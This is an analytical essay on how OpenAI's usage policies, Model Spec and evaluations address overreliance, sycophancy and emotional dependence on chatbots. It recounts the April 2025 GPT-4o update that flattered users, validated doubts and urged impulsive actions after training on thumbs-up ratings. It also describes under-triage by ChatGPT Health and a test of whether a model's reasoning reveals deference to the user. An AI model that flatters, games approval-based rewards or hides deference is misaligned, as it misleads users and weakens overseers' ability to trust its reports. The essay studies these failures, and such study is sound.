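*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found disclaimers in 26.3% of answers to medical questions in 2022 and in 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 2025 figure is an average across models, so the comparison doesn't show the trend for OpenAI alone. The early disclaimers were also badly placed. They appeared in 80.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on drug safety and interactions, where a confident error could poison someone.

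The loss of these disclaimers may therefore matter little. It would be an improvement if models now flagged the specific claims they had low confidence in, but counting disclaimers can't show whether they do. The Model Spec has since given OpenAI's models separate instructions for regulated advice.

In 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate chatbot to which people can upload their medical information. According to *ChatGPT Health 'under-triaged' half of medical emergencies in a new study*, more than 40 million people worldwide already used ChatGPT for health care questions. For the study, published in *Nature Medicine*, researchers gave ChatGPT Health realistic cases and asked how urgently each patient needed care. The chatbot underestimated the urgency of half of the emergencies. The researchers cautioned that they tested the system at one point in time and that updates may change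 its performance, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*.

The result concerns the quality of the advice. It doesn't measure overreliance, which would require knowing how many patients would have stayed at home because of the advice. Still, a person with chest pain who is told she can wait until tomorrow has little time to look for a second source.

### The confusion of October 2025

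In the days after 29 October 2025, many people came to believe that ChatGPT had stopped giving medical and legal advice. The betting platform Kalshi said so in a post it later deleted. News Ghana's *OpenAI Restricts ChatGPT From Providing Professional Medical and Legal Advice* reported that the chatbot would no longer name medications, give dosages or write lawsuit templates, and that it was now officially an educational tool. *ChatGPT's usage terms now forbid it from giving legal and medical advice*, a web forum post, passed on user reports that ChatGPT was refusing some medical questions.

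They had taken a rule about customers for a change in the model. Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, replied that the claims were "not true", as *No, ChatGPT hasn't added a ban on giving legal and health advice* reported. The model's behaviour had not changed, he wrote, and the rule was not new. Bloomberg Government found that ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request. (The ban on dosages in the false reports does resemble how OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to answer in 2023.)

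Good evidence supports most of Singhal's reply. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* found similar warnings in older versions of the policies. A printout shows that OpenAI had posted the new text by 3 October, almost four weeks before the rumours. CTV News' *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice* compared the new text with the January 2025 version, which already restricted "tailored legal, medical/health, or financial advice".

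But "not a new change to our terms" was a little too strong. If Lunar AI's copy reliably shows the earlier layout, the older rule was for builders, and the merger extended it to everyone who used ChatGPT. Readers who thought something had changed for ordinary users therefore had a point about the terms, although they were wrong about the chatbot itself.

OpenAI changed the rule again a year later, but few people had reason to notice. OpenAI's summary of the changes, *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026), mentions "requirements for high-stakes uses" but not advice. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) focuses on the new limits on training rival models.

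### From a user's trust to a customer's duty

The system card treats overreliance largely as a state of mind in users, who trust the model too much and stop watching for errors. The usage policies turn this concern into a requirement to involve a professional or a human reviewer in certain kinds of work.

The change makes sense because nobody can enforce a rule against trusting too much. OpenAI can see that an app sells legal advice, but not whether a reader is vigilant. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that developers make usage policies legally binding by including them in their terms of service or licences. A company that serves its models through an API can also cut off users who break the rules, and *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* mentions a developer whose account OpenAI banned under its usage policies.

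The duty also assigns the checking to people better able to do it. A doctor who reads a reply about drug interactions will catch errors that the patient could not. And it focuses review on decisions where a mistake could make someone lose their home, job or health, which is sensible when reviewers' time is scarce.

However, OpenAI's ability to enforce these rules is limited. It can monitor what an app asks the model and what the model replies, but not whether a lawyer reads the reply carefully. Mata's lawyers were licensed professionals, so they would have met the 2025 rule on advice. That safeguard depends on professionals not overrelying on the model themselves.

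Most everyday reliance falls outside the duty. Suppose a tenant asks ChatGPT how long tenants have to appeal, and it gives him the wrong number of days. The duty does not apply because no company is advising him, the question is general, and nothing has been automated. He could still miss the deadline, just as he could if he had bought tailored advice from an app and it gave the same wrong answer.

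The duty could even move people from checked advice to unchecked advice. If an app gives 1,000 medical answers, 50 of them wrong, and pays doctors who catch 40 of the errors, 10 get through. If the doctors' fees then drive half of the app's customers to ask ChatGPT directly, and those customers catch only a fifth of the errors, 25 get through, 5 among those who stay and 20 among those who leave. Some of those who leave might have asked ChatGPT in any case. Similarly, Oliver Roberts, a lawyer whom Bloomberg Government interviewed, thought the 2025 policy would mainly hurt people who represent themselves in court, because they would go on using ChatGPT for legal advice anyway.

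Lawyers largely read the 2025 wording as protection for OpenAI. Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen told Bloomberg Government that the company meant to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as it could. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* likewise described the revisions as an attempt to limit liability, while the tools continued to answer as before. OpenAI did not respond when Bloomberg Government asked about its intent. A clause can both protect a company and reduce harm, but this one could protect OpenAI without reducing harm, because it limits claims whether or not anyone checks more answers. Roberts doubted that it would necessarily hold up in court.

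FeedBagel's *OpenAI Clarifies ChatGPT Cannot Provide Tailored Legal or Medical Advice*, a digest of news reports, notes that OpenAI cited violations of its terms of use when it denied liability for the death by suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family had sued the company. OpenAI's *Service terms* also hold builders of GPTs "solely responsible" for output based on the instructions and content they supply, although OpenAI trained the model that produces it.

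The usage policies bind OpenAI's customers but not OpenAI itself. A start-up that offers tailored medical advice must involve a licensed professional if the advice requires a licence, while OpenAI runs ChatGPT Health itself and describes ChatGPT as a way to "understand" health information. Giving medical advice may be legally different from helping someone understand health information, but a patient who uploads her test results and asks whether to go to hospital is unlikely to notice the difference.

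Users take on even more of the work when they use agents. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, which tracks changes in companies' terms, describes an update of 30 September 2026 that requires people who deploy OpenAI's autonomous agents to set limits, monitor what the agents do and take responsibility for their transactions. Passi and Vorvoreanu warned in 2022 that people who overrely on a system struggle to oversee it. For example, someone who hands her bills to an agent so that she can stop thinking about them is unlikely to check each payment.

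## How the Model Spec tells models to handle trust and dependence

Usage policies bind people, so they can't make a chatbot admit that it is unsure of an answer. OpenAI puts instructions like that in the Model Spec, which covers more of the GPT-4 system card's overreliance category than the policies do. The Spec gives some parts of the category more weight than others. A developer or user can override its main rule about expressing doubt without mentioning it, but nobody in a conversation can override its rule about emotional attachment.

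### How the versions differ

| Version | What it contained or added on trust and dependence |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | First draft, with "Express uncertainty" as a default |
| February 2025 | A set of principles called "Seek the truth together" |
| September 2025 | A new top level of authority, a ban on the model having goals of its own, and rules for agents |
| October 2025 | "Respect real-world ties", and guidance on delusions and mania |
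| December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| August 2026 | Guidance on false premises and on relationships with teenagers, and "Be clear about capabilities and limits" |

OpenAI's February 2025 announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, says models should "empower users to make their own best decisions", as a high-integrity human assistant would. The late 2025 additions deal more with what the model does for people and how attached they become to it. In the December principles, for example, OpenAI tells models to encourage at-risk teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults, and to make clear that AI can't replace real-world care.

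In August 2026, OpenAI again addressed the reliability of answers. Its guidance on false or unsupported premises fits Schwartz's case well, since his requests assumed that helpful precedents existed.

### "Trust" and "reliance" in OpenAI's wording

The 27 October Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) does not contain "dependence" or any form of "calibrate". "Reliance" occurs only in two sample replies unrelated to AI, about commercial dog breeding and commuting by car. Three of the uses of "rely" and "relying" are relevant here. Under the spec, users should not rely solely on the model for legal, medical or financial questions. A model deciding whether to express doubt should consider what could happen to someone relying on a wrong answer. In a sample bad reply, the model invites an unhappy user to turn to it instead of relying on friends.

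The Model Spec mentions "trust" more often, usually as something the model should earn. It says that honesty builds trust and sycophancy "erodes" it. Only one passage, which tells the model to "be mindful of the trust users place in it", comes close to the GPT-4 system card's concern about overreliance.

"Calibrated trust" is therefore a commentator's summary of these rules. OpenAI's March 2026 essay on the Spec doesn't use the phrase either. It refers to "calibrated expression of uncertainty", which describes the model's wording, something OpenAI can train, rather than what the tenant believes after reading the answer.

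The GPT-4 card treated growing trust as a source of danger, whereas the Spec treats it mostly as a reward for good conduct. These views are compatible, because a more honest model deserves more trust but a user may still trust it too much. The Spec gives little guidance on how to handle such a user. The phrase "emotional reliance" comes from OpenAI's summary of the new section on real-world ties in the release notes, and doesn't appear in the October text either.

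### Which rules people can override

OpenAI assigns each rule a level of authority, which determines who can set it aside:

| Rule in October 2025 | Level | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Respect real-world ties; no other objectives | Root | Nobody, including OpenAI through a system message |
| Give information without regulated advice | Developer | OpenAI and developers |
| Do not lie; don't be sycophantic; avoid factual errors | User | Also users, but only by explicit instruction |
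| Express uncertainty; highlight possible misalignments | Guideline | Also users, even by implication |

OpenAI introduced the root level in September 2025. Before then, the top level had the same authority as OpenAI's system messages.

The low rank of "Express uncertainty" matters less than it appears to in the table, because two user-level rules also cover uncertainty. The honesty rule requires the model to clarify uncertainty when needed, and the rule on factual errors requires it to hedge if it lacks confidence. A user who asks for a jokey tone might implicitly cancel a guideline, but a hint isn't enough to remove a user-level rule. For this reason, OpenAI called defaults such as truthfulness "anchors for trust and predictability" in its March essay. A developer can still remove both rules with a plain instruction, which the app's users may never see.

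### When the model should express doubt

OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a model should communicate uncertainty when this "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". A model may not need to mention doubt about a song's release date in a casual chat. But it should tell a tenant if it is unsure about an appeal deadline, even if the tenant would probably ignore the warning, because "or should" covers that case.

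The model has to weigh how unsure it is and how much harm a wrong answer could do. OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst:

1. A confident right answer
2. A hedged right answer
3. No answer
4. A hedged wrong answer
5. A confident wrong answer

OpenAI attaches no scores to these, so the ranking alone doesn't tell a model how sure it must be. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −1 and −3 points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected scores are:

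Hedged answer = 0.8*p* − (1 − *p*)

Confident answer = *p* − 3(1 − *p*)

Hedging beats silence once *p* exceeds 56%, and confidence beats hedging above 91%. If the stakes rise so that the two kinds of wrong answer cost 2 and 10 points, both thresholds rise too:

| | Give no answer | Hedge | Answer confidently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower stakes | Below 56% | 56% to 91% | Above 91% |
| Higher stakes | Below 71% | 71% to 98% | Above 98% |

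OpenAI's ranking improves on the single threshold that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, under which a model gives the same plain answer at 76% and 99% confidence. The ranking lets the reader learn how confident the model is. However, someone still has to choose the scores, and the model has to accurately estimate its own chance of being right.

The Model Spec illustrates that self-knowledge with two questions about MD5 hashes, which are 32-character strings that a program computes from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so a model may remember it and, if it does, should state it plainly. The model is unlikely to have seen the hash of "gremlin", so it should admit that it isn't sure and recommend a program that can compute it. OpenAI marks even a hedged wrong guess as a violation. Because the questions look almost identical, the model behaves correctly only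 if it can tell whether it remembers a hash or is making one up.

The Model Spec also doesn't allow the model to avoid mistakes by giving up early. If the model tries several approaches to a hard math problem and fails, saying so is a minor issue, but answering "This question is too hard for me" is a violation.

#### The words it should use

OpenAI prefers that models express uncertainty in everyday phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure", and give percentages only when someone asks for them. Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges like these reduced users' agreement with a medical search engine, which is some evidence for the choice. However, a reader can't tell whether "I think" means 60% or 85%.

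Some of the suggested phrases, such as "If my information is up to date", give the reason for the doubt, which may make them more useful than a number. A tenant who reads that phrase knows to check for a recent change in the law, but he wouldn't know where to start if he read only "80%".

The model should round uncertain quantities. It may write that over 100 species of large animals died out in the last ice age, but not that 127 did. The rule is easy to follow and avoids false precision, which can make an invented figure look researched.

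Elsewhere in the Spec, OpenAI tells models to avoid excessive hedging, disclaimers and reminders that they are AI, because these waste time and can seem condescending. That should help reduce the habituation the GPT-4 card described. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to produce fewer unnecessary caveats. Whether that helped depends on which caveats the update removed, and the announcement gives no figures.

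### Agreement, honesty and time spent

The Model Spec's rule against sycophancy took on practical importance in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users. Under the rule, the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how someone phrases the question, and the model shouldn't change its position just to agree. In one example, a user shares a haiku about eating McDonald's in a hotel room and asks for an opinion. The model may enjoy the poem, but it breaks the rule if it only praises the poem without mentioning that the lines don't follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern.

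The model also must not mislead users out of kindness. If a man who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, the model must not assure him that she will. If a user insists that the Earth is flat, the model should stand by the scientific consensus without pressing the argument. The user can still ignore the correction, but he won't hear the model repeat his error and take that as independent confirmation.

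#### Being an AI

Under the Model Spec, the model should not pretend to be human or to have feelings, but should respond naturally to pleasantries. OpenAI doesn't draw this line very clearly. When a user calls the model his favourite AI, the approved reply is to thank him, tell him "it means a lot" and look forward to many more conversations. Reminding him that compliments don't mean much to a language model counts as a violation. The approved reply is friendlier, but comes close to claiming a feeling.

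The rule against claiming to be human is a user-level rule, so judged by its rank alone, a developer could override it. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a developer's bot called Fred may deflect when someone asks whether it runs on GPT-4. OpenAI notes that misleading people with a model's output may break its usage policies. The GPT-4 system card's advice that developers shouldn't imply a system is human has become a default for the model, and the usage policies may still restrict developers who override it.

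#### Time spent

OpenAI wrote in its March 2026 essay that the "No other objectives" section of the Model Spec commits it to optimising for user benefit rather than revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The October 2025 text of that section lists revenue, self-preservation and enforcing morality among the goals a model must not adopt. It has no clause on time spent, but the list is only illustrative and the general ban on other goals would cover it.

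A commitment about how OpenAI optimises its models is more useful here than a ban on the model's goals. A model without the goal of keeping people online could still have learned habits that keep them there, if users rewarded those habits in training. Also in March 2026, OpenAI reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant, giving "You'll never believe…" as one example. Such phrases invite another message whether or not the user needs one. OpenAI presented the change as an improvement in tone.

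"Non-beneficial" is also hard to apply. A widower who talks to ChatGPT for three hours every night may consider the time well spent, and his daughter may disagree. The style rules don't resolve this, because they say the model shouldn't ask questions merely to keep a conversation going but also shouldn't try to end it before the user does.

### Legal, medical and financial questions

On sensitive topics, the model should give information without "definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional". It should add a short disclaimer, a suggestion to seek qualified help, or both.

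In one Model Spec example, a user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. OpenAI rejects the reply "You have orthostatic hypotension." The approved reply says this condition is the typical cause, explains it, and lists things that can bring it on. It also recommends seeing a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe, which tells the user when to stop relying on the answer.

A disclaimer isn't enough by itself. When a user asks whether to buy a company's stock, the model should help them think the decision through, for instance by offering to set out the cases for and against. It fails if it only explains that it isn't a licensed adviser and that the decision depends on the user's goals. This guidance clearly improves on the rubric OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which required similar caution in every reply.

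The rule has developer-level authority, so a hospital could switch it off in a tool for its own doctors, but a patient using ChatGPT can't switch it off by asking ChatGPT to skip the warnings.

### Does OpenAI expect users to check?

In a comment on regulated advice, OpenAI notes that ChatGPT has a general notice asking users to check important facts, and adds that they should not rely solely on the model "in these kinds of situations". This instruction applies only to sensitive topics, and it is not a prediction that users will follow it.

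The Model Spec makes the model responsible for handling its own uncertainty. When the model lacks confidence, it should look for more information, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer, and leave out inessential details it is unsure of. It should suggest that the user check its work only when it has a reason to. For instance, after writing a poem with a difficult syllable count, it should mention that the user may want to double-check the lines.

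That division of labour makes sense if the GPT-4 card was right that people check less as models improve, because work on the model still helps users who have stopped checking. But OpenAI gives the model no way to respond to a user whose attention has faded, so the same rules apply even after someone has accepted fifty answers in a row without question.

OpenAI accounts for fading attention in its rules for agents, warning that asking people to confirm every trivial action could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". It wants the user and the agent to agree in advance on a scope, such as a $4,000 budget and a deadline for booking a business trip, so that the agent asks only about the decisions that matter. The same reasoning would apply to a model's answers, where a few well-placed reminders to check would probably work better than a permanent notice.

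### Respect real-world ties

In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on emotional reliance, which the GPT-4 card had barely discussed. The model should support a user's connection to the wider world, even if the user sees the model as a companion. It must not take part in any relationship that undermines the person's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions".

OpenAI says it imposes root rules only when it believes they are necessary for the broad range of people who will use the technology. Most are prohibitions, such as those on weapons instructions and sexual content involving minors. Discouraging users from seeing their friends also violates a root rule, so a company that sells an AI girlfriend can't instruct the model to do it, and a customer can't request it either.

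Four examples show where OpenAI draws the line:

| The user | What the model may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Has romantic feelings for the model | Accept them warmly, and say they are okay if they don't harm real relationships | Claim a special connection and tell the user not to worry about other people |
| Wants to stop talking to all her friends | Sympathise, and suggest telling them how she feels or talking to someone else she trusts | Agree that people let you down, and offer itself instead |
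| Asks whether to break up with a boyfriend | Ask what changed and when | Answer yes |
| Feels lonely tonight | Offer to talk | Wish it could hold the user, and call them special |

The section allows companionship. In the last example, the approved reply offers company without mentioning anyone else the user could call. The section also bans only some flirtation. The model may not *proactively* flirt or initiate "undue" familiarity, but the rule is less clear when the user starts a romantic conversation. The broader ban on harmful relationships still applies in that case.

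That ban is harder to apply than the examples suggest, because it depends on what happens in the user's life outside the chat. In the first example, the model says the feelings are fine if they don't cause the user to withdraw from what matters, and leaves the user to judge whether they do. Someone who has already withdrawn may judge this badly. OpenAI acknowledged in its March 2026 essay that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation. The model can't reliably tell whether a user has stopped seeing friends, even though it can reliably avoid saying "you mean the world to me".

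OpenAI included the breakup example, which isn't about isolation, under an instruction for the model to help users "build tools" for navigating the world instead of making decisions for them. This instruction is the closest the October 2025 Spec comes to a rule against depending on a model's judgement, and it has root status because OpenAI put it in a section about relationships.

### A user who hands over every decision

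Suppose a man moves to a new city and tells ChatGPT to make all his decisions from now on, without hedging or explanations. The model should generally follow users' instructions, and he is exercising his autonomy by choosing to delegate. It can pick his lunch, for example, because OpenAI wants its advice to be concrete and practical.

Other requests have clear answers too. If he asks whether to stop taking his blood pressure tablets, the rule on regulated advice applies, and he doesn't have the authority to waive it. If he asks whether to leave his girlfriend, the model should help him think it through without deciding for him.

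A job offer is a harder case, but the sentence about making decisions for users applies beyond romance, and OpenAI's note on the breakup example refers to "big life decisions" in general. That suggests the model should help the user compare the offer with his current job and leave the choice to him. In another example, a user who is quitting the next day asks for a resignation letter. The model should first point out that he has said he is saving for a home and needs a stable income. This challenges a decision he has already made, but under the rule on possible misalignments, the model should respect his choice once he understands the concern.

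When a user lets a model make his decisions, the Spec handles the large ones reasonably well but gives less guidance on the arrangement as a whole. It would be absurd for the model to refuse harmless requests about what to eat for lunch, which film to watch, how to get to work or how to answer a friend's text. But after six months of them, he might find it hard to choose a restaurant without his phone. He hasn't lost any friends, so the ban on harmful relationships doesn't clearly apply, and OpenAI sets no limit on the number of decisions a model may make for someone.

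If a user has spent a week asking where to eat lunch, the model could offer a short list of places he tends to like and let him pick. This seems a reasonable compromise based on the instruction to build tools, but OpenAI gives no example of it, and it would work only if the model remembered the earlier requests.

### How well models follow the Spec

The Spec's rules are targets, which OpenAI usually sets up to three months ahead of what its models can do. *SpecEval* (September 2025), a study by outside researchers, found an average adherence of 79% for GPT-4.1, with weaker results on regulated advice. Those weaker results are worrying because regulated advice is where OpenAI most wants people to look beyond the model's answer. They are also consistent with the low rate of medical disclaimers that other researchers found in 2025.

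OpenAI published a broader test of its own six months later. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) used 596 short conversations to test 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Each came with a note on what compliance required. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median score was 6 or 7.

| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
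| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The rise from GPT-4o is too large to be chance. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that part of it may be because the older models came out before some of the rules. The two-point drop from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking is about a dozen conversations and may be chance. GPT-5 Thinking also graded its own replies and got the highest score. The researchers had checked the grading notes against human labels, which makes a large bias less likely but doesn't rule out a small one.

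GPT-5 Thinking scored almost 30 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on the Spec's "Do the best work" section, one of the largest gains. That section includes the rule against factual errors, so newer models probably make fewer mistakes that users have to catch.

The overall percentages are a poor measure of how models handle trust and dependence. Every prompt has equal weight, so a badly formatted reply counts as much as one that tells a lonely user to give up on friends. With fewer than three conversations per clause on average, the test can't precisely measure adherence to any one clause. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously and plan to add longer and adversarial conversations.

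Testing with longer conversations would help most with the rules in this area. A grader can tell from one reply whether a model flirted or made up a hash, but needs many answers to judge whether the model's hedges match its errors. To test the case of the man who hands over his decisions, OpenAI would need to follow a simulated user through weeks of small requests and check whether the model ever changed its approach.

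## Sycophancy and emotional reliance become tested categories

The GPT-4 system card mentioned sycophancy only in a footnote. It did not name emotional reliance, and the closest it came was advice not to imply that a system is human. OpenAI has since given both sycophancy and emotional reliance a policy and a published score. By July 2026 it was using long simulated conversations to test its models on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, though not with a user who hands over every decision.

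### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on 2 May, adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

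If a woman tells ChatGPT that she is going to resign after one argument with her manager, and the model praises her courage, she may later regret resigning. The usual measure of overreliance would miss this exchange because it counts wrong answers that users accept, and the model made no factual error.

OpenAI traced the problem to training. Its models learn from several reward signals, which score replies so that training can make high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

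A made-up example shows how that can happen. Let a candid reply to the woman score 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The total depends on how much weight the ratings get:

| Weight on user ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Training favours candour until the weight on ratings passes 37.5%, and then it favours flattery, even if nobody wants a flattering model.

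OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report a test that removed the changes one at a time. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had more simply blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback". Such feedback is limited because someone who rates a reply seconds after reading it can't yet know whether the advice was good.

### What the expert testers noticed

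Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability, behaviour and safety, and had experienced staff talk to the model. It also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use. The automated results generally looked good and the users seemed to like the new version, but some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

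The testers didn't call the problem sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI chose good results from automated tests and A/B tests over the testers' vague unease, and later said this was "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) agreed in a blog post on the day of the post-mortem, describing this decision as the biggest miss.

That criticism is a little hard on OpenAI, since a company that stopped every release that felt slightly off would release very little. The A/B test was the bigger problem. It measured whether people liked the replies, which is what the new reward signal had trained the model to achieve. If flattery got good ratings in training, it would probably get them in the test too, so the test was a poor check for it.

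OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while and the Model Spec discouraged it. It was researching emotional reliance and "mirroring", but had not made either part of the process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, which didn't cover cases like a woman who wants to resign. Until May 2025, even the tests of hallucination and deception served more to track progress than to stop a release, so a bad result on the best-measured part of overreliance would not usually have held a model back.

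OpenAI didn't announce the change in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Users who had learned over months how far to trust ChatGPT's advice were now talking to a more agreeable model under the same name, so their trust may no longer have been well calibrated.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even on qualitative evidence. It would also let volunteers try some models early and explain known limitations when it announced updates. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had also planned to change training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use would become a larger part of its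 safety work.

### A score for sycophancy

The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 contained the promised measurements. OpenAI scored models' replies for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use, and also used such scores as a reward signal in training. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the slower "thinking" version 0.040, where lower is better. In early measurements of real use, GPT-5 was sycophantic 69% less often than the latest GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

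A model trained on a score may learn to satisfy the scorer without becoming more candid. That is less of a worry here because sycophancy fell about as much in real use as in the test (64% for the main model). Both measurements still rely on OpenAI's judgement of what counts as flattery. The same praise can be accurate for a good essay and flattery for a bad one, so only someone who has judged the essay can tell which it is.

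Sycophancy has since become less visible in OpenAI's reports. Neither the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, nor *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August update, lists sycophancy in its table of contents. OpenAI may well still test for it before release, as it promised, but these cards have no dedicated heading where a reader could follow the 2025 score.

The July card does include a related test, in which OpenAI checks whether a second model can tell from a model's written reasoning that a user's suggestion influenced the answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three GPT-5.6 models, mentioned the user's suggested answer as an influence less often than GPT-5.5 had. On medical questions, it more often connected the patient's own diagnosis to its conclusion. The test measures whether an observer could detect deference, not how often the model defers, so a model that deferred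 constantly but said so in its reasoning would do well.

### Does agreement make people trust a model more?

Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested the link between sycophancy and trust. They first compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 50% more often, even when a user described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two preregistered experiments with a total of 1,604 participants. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model.

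Participants who got sycophantic replies became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

In these experiments, people put more trust in replies that agreed with them, but agreement is a poor guide to whether advice is sound. This goes beyond OpenAI's concern in 2023, which was that trust would grow as models became more accurate. It also explains why thumbs-up ratings are a risky reward, since people gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise.

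The evidence on dependence is weaker than the evidence on trust. People can want to use a model again without depending on it, and the experiments didn't follow participants for months to see whether they stopped asking friends for advice. A quarrel between sisters also has no correct answer to check against, so nobody can calculate an overreliance rate from these results.

### What OpenAI saw when it gave GPT-4o a voice

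OpenAI had started to write about attachment eight months before it released the flattering update. GPT-4o could listen and speak, and it answered in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person in conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published that August, has a section called "Anthropomorphization and Emotional Reliance". (Anthropomorphization means attributing human traits to something that isn't human.)

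OpenAI claimed there that a human-like voice might make people believe hallucinations more readily, leading to "increasingly miscalibrated trust". Separately, it claimed that people might form social relationships with the model and need other people less, which could help lonely people but might harm healthy relationships. It also wondered whether the model might affect people's manners, because it lets users interrupt at any time, which would be rude between people.

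OpenAI did not test the claim about trust directly. The closest test in the card was a study of political persuasion with over 3,800 participants. Audio clips voiced by GPT-4o shifted opinions 78% as much as clips voiced by people, and conversations with it 65% as much as conversations with a person. The voice therefore wasn't unusually persuasive by human standards, but the study compared it with people rather than with text, so it can't show whether a spoken error is more convincing than the same error in writing. The study does show that OpenAI could run large experiments on users when it chose to.

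OpenAI observed signs of possible attachment during red teaming and tests with internal users. Some people used language that might indicate a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." More than 100 external red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, took part between March and June 2024, and anthropomorphism was among the subjects they covered. In the final phase, they used the voice mode on a phone, as customers would.

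Here, unlike in the GPT-4 card, OpenAI reported what people said to the model. But the evidence is limited. The card doesn't give the number of such remarks, and a tester whose access ended that evening may only have been stating a fact. OpenAI said the instances appeared benign and asked for research over longer periods and with more varied users.

The section appears under societal impacts, along with health and science. The card's sections on unauthorised voices and speaker identification each describe a safeguard and give a test result, but this one does neither. It still uses the earlier term, in a remark that a model which completes tasks and remembers details about a user creates "the potential for over-reliance and dependence".

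### The studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab

OpenAI published longer studies with the MIT Media Lab in March 2025. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations, and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues, so an average over all users would be little help in understanding the people most at risk.

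The companion study was a randomised trial with 981 participants, who used ChatGPT for 28 days and sent more than 300,000 messages. The researchers assigned each person to one way of talking to it and one kind of conversation:

- text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice
- personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic the participant liked

Each of the nine groups had about 109 people. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

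At first, people who used a voice seemed less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, but the advantage shrank with heavy use, especially for the neutral voice. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to lower emotional dependence. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence. Even someone who asks a chatbot only about recipes and meeting schedules may come to depend on it, which makes the line between emotional and ordinary reliance less clear than OpenAI's later categories suggest.

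People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable in every group. This result is the hardest to interpret because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic at random but let participants decide how much to talk. Lonely people may simply have talked more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT left people better or worse off than four weeks without it.

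### Lawsuits and regulators

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death, alleging among other things that it had designed GPT-4o in ways that fostered psychological dependence. OpenAI denied liability. The next month the US Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion-like chatbots on children and teenagers. In October, California adopted a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to a machine.

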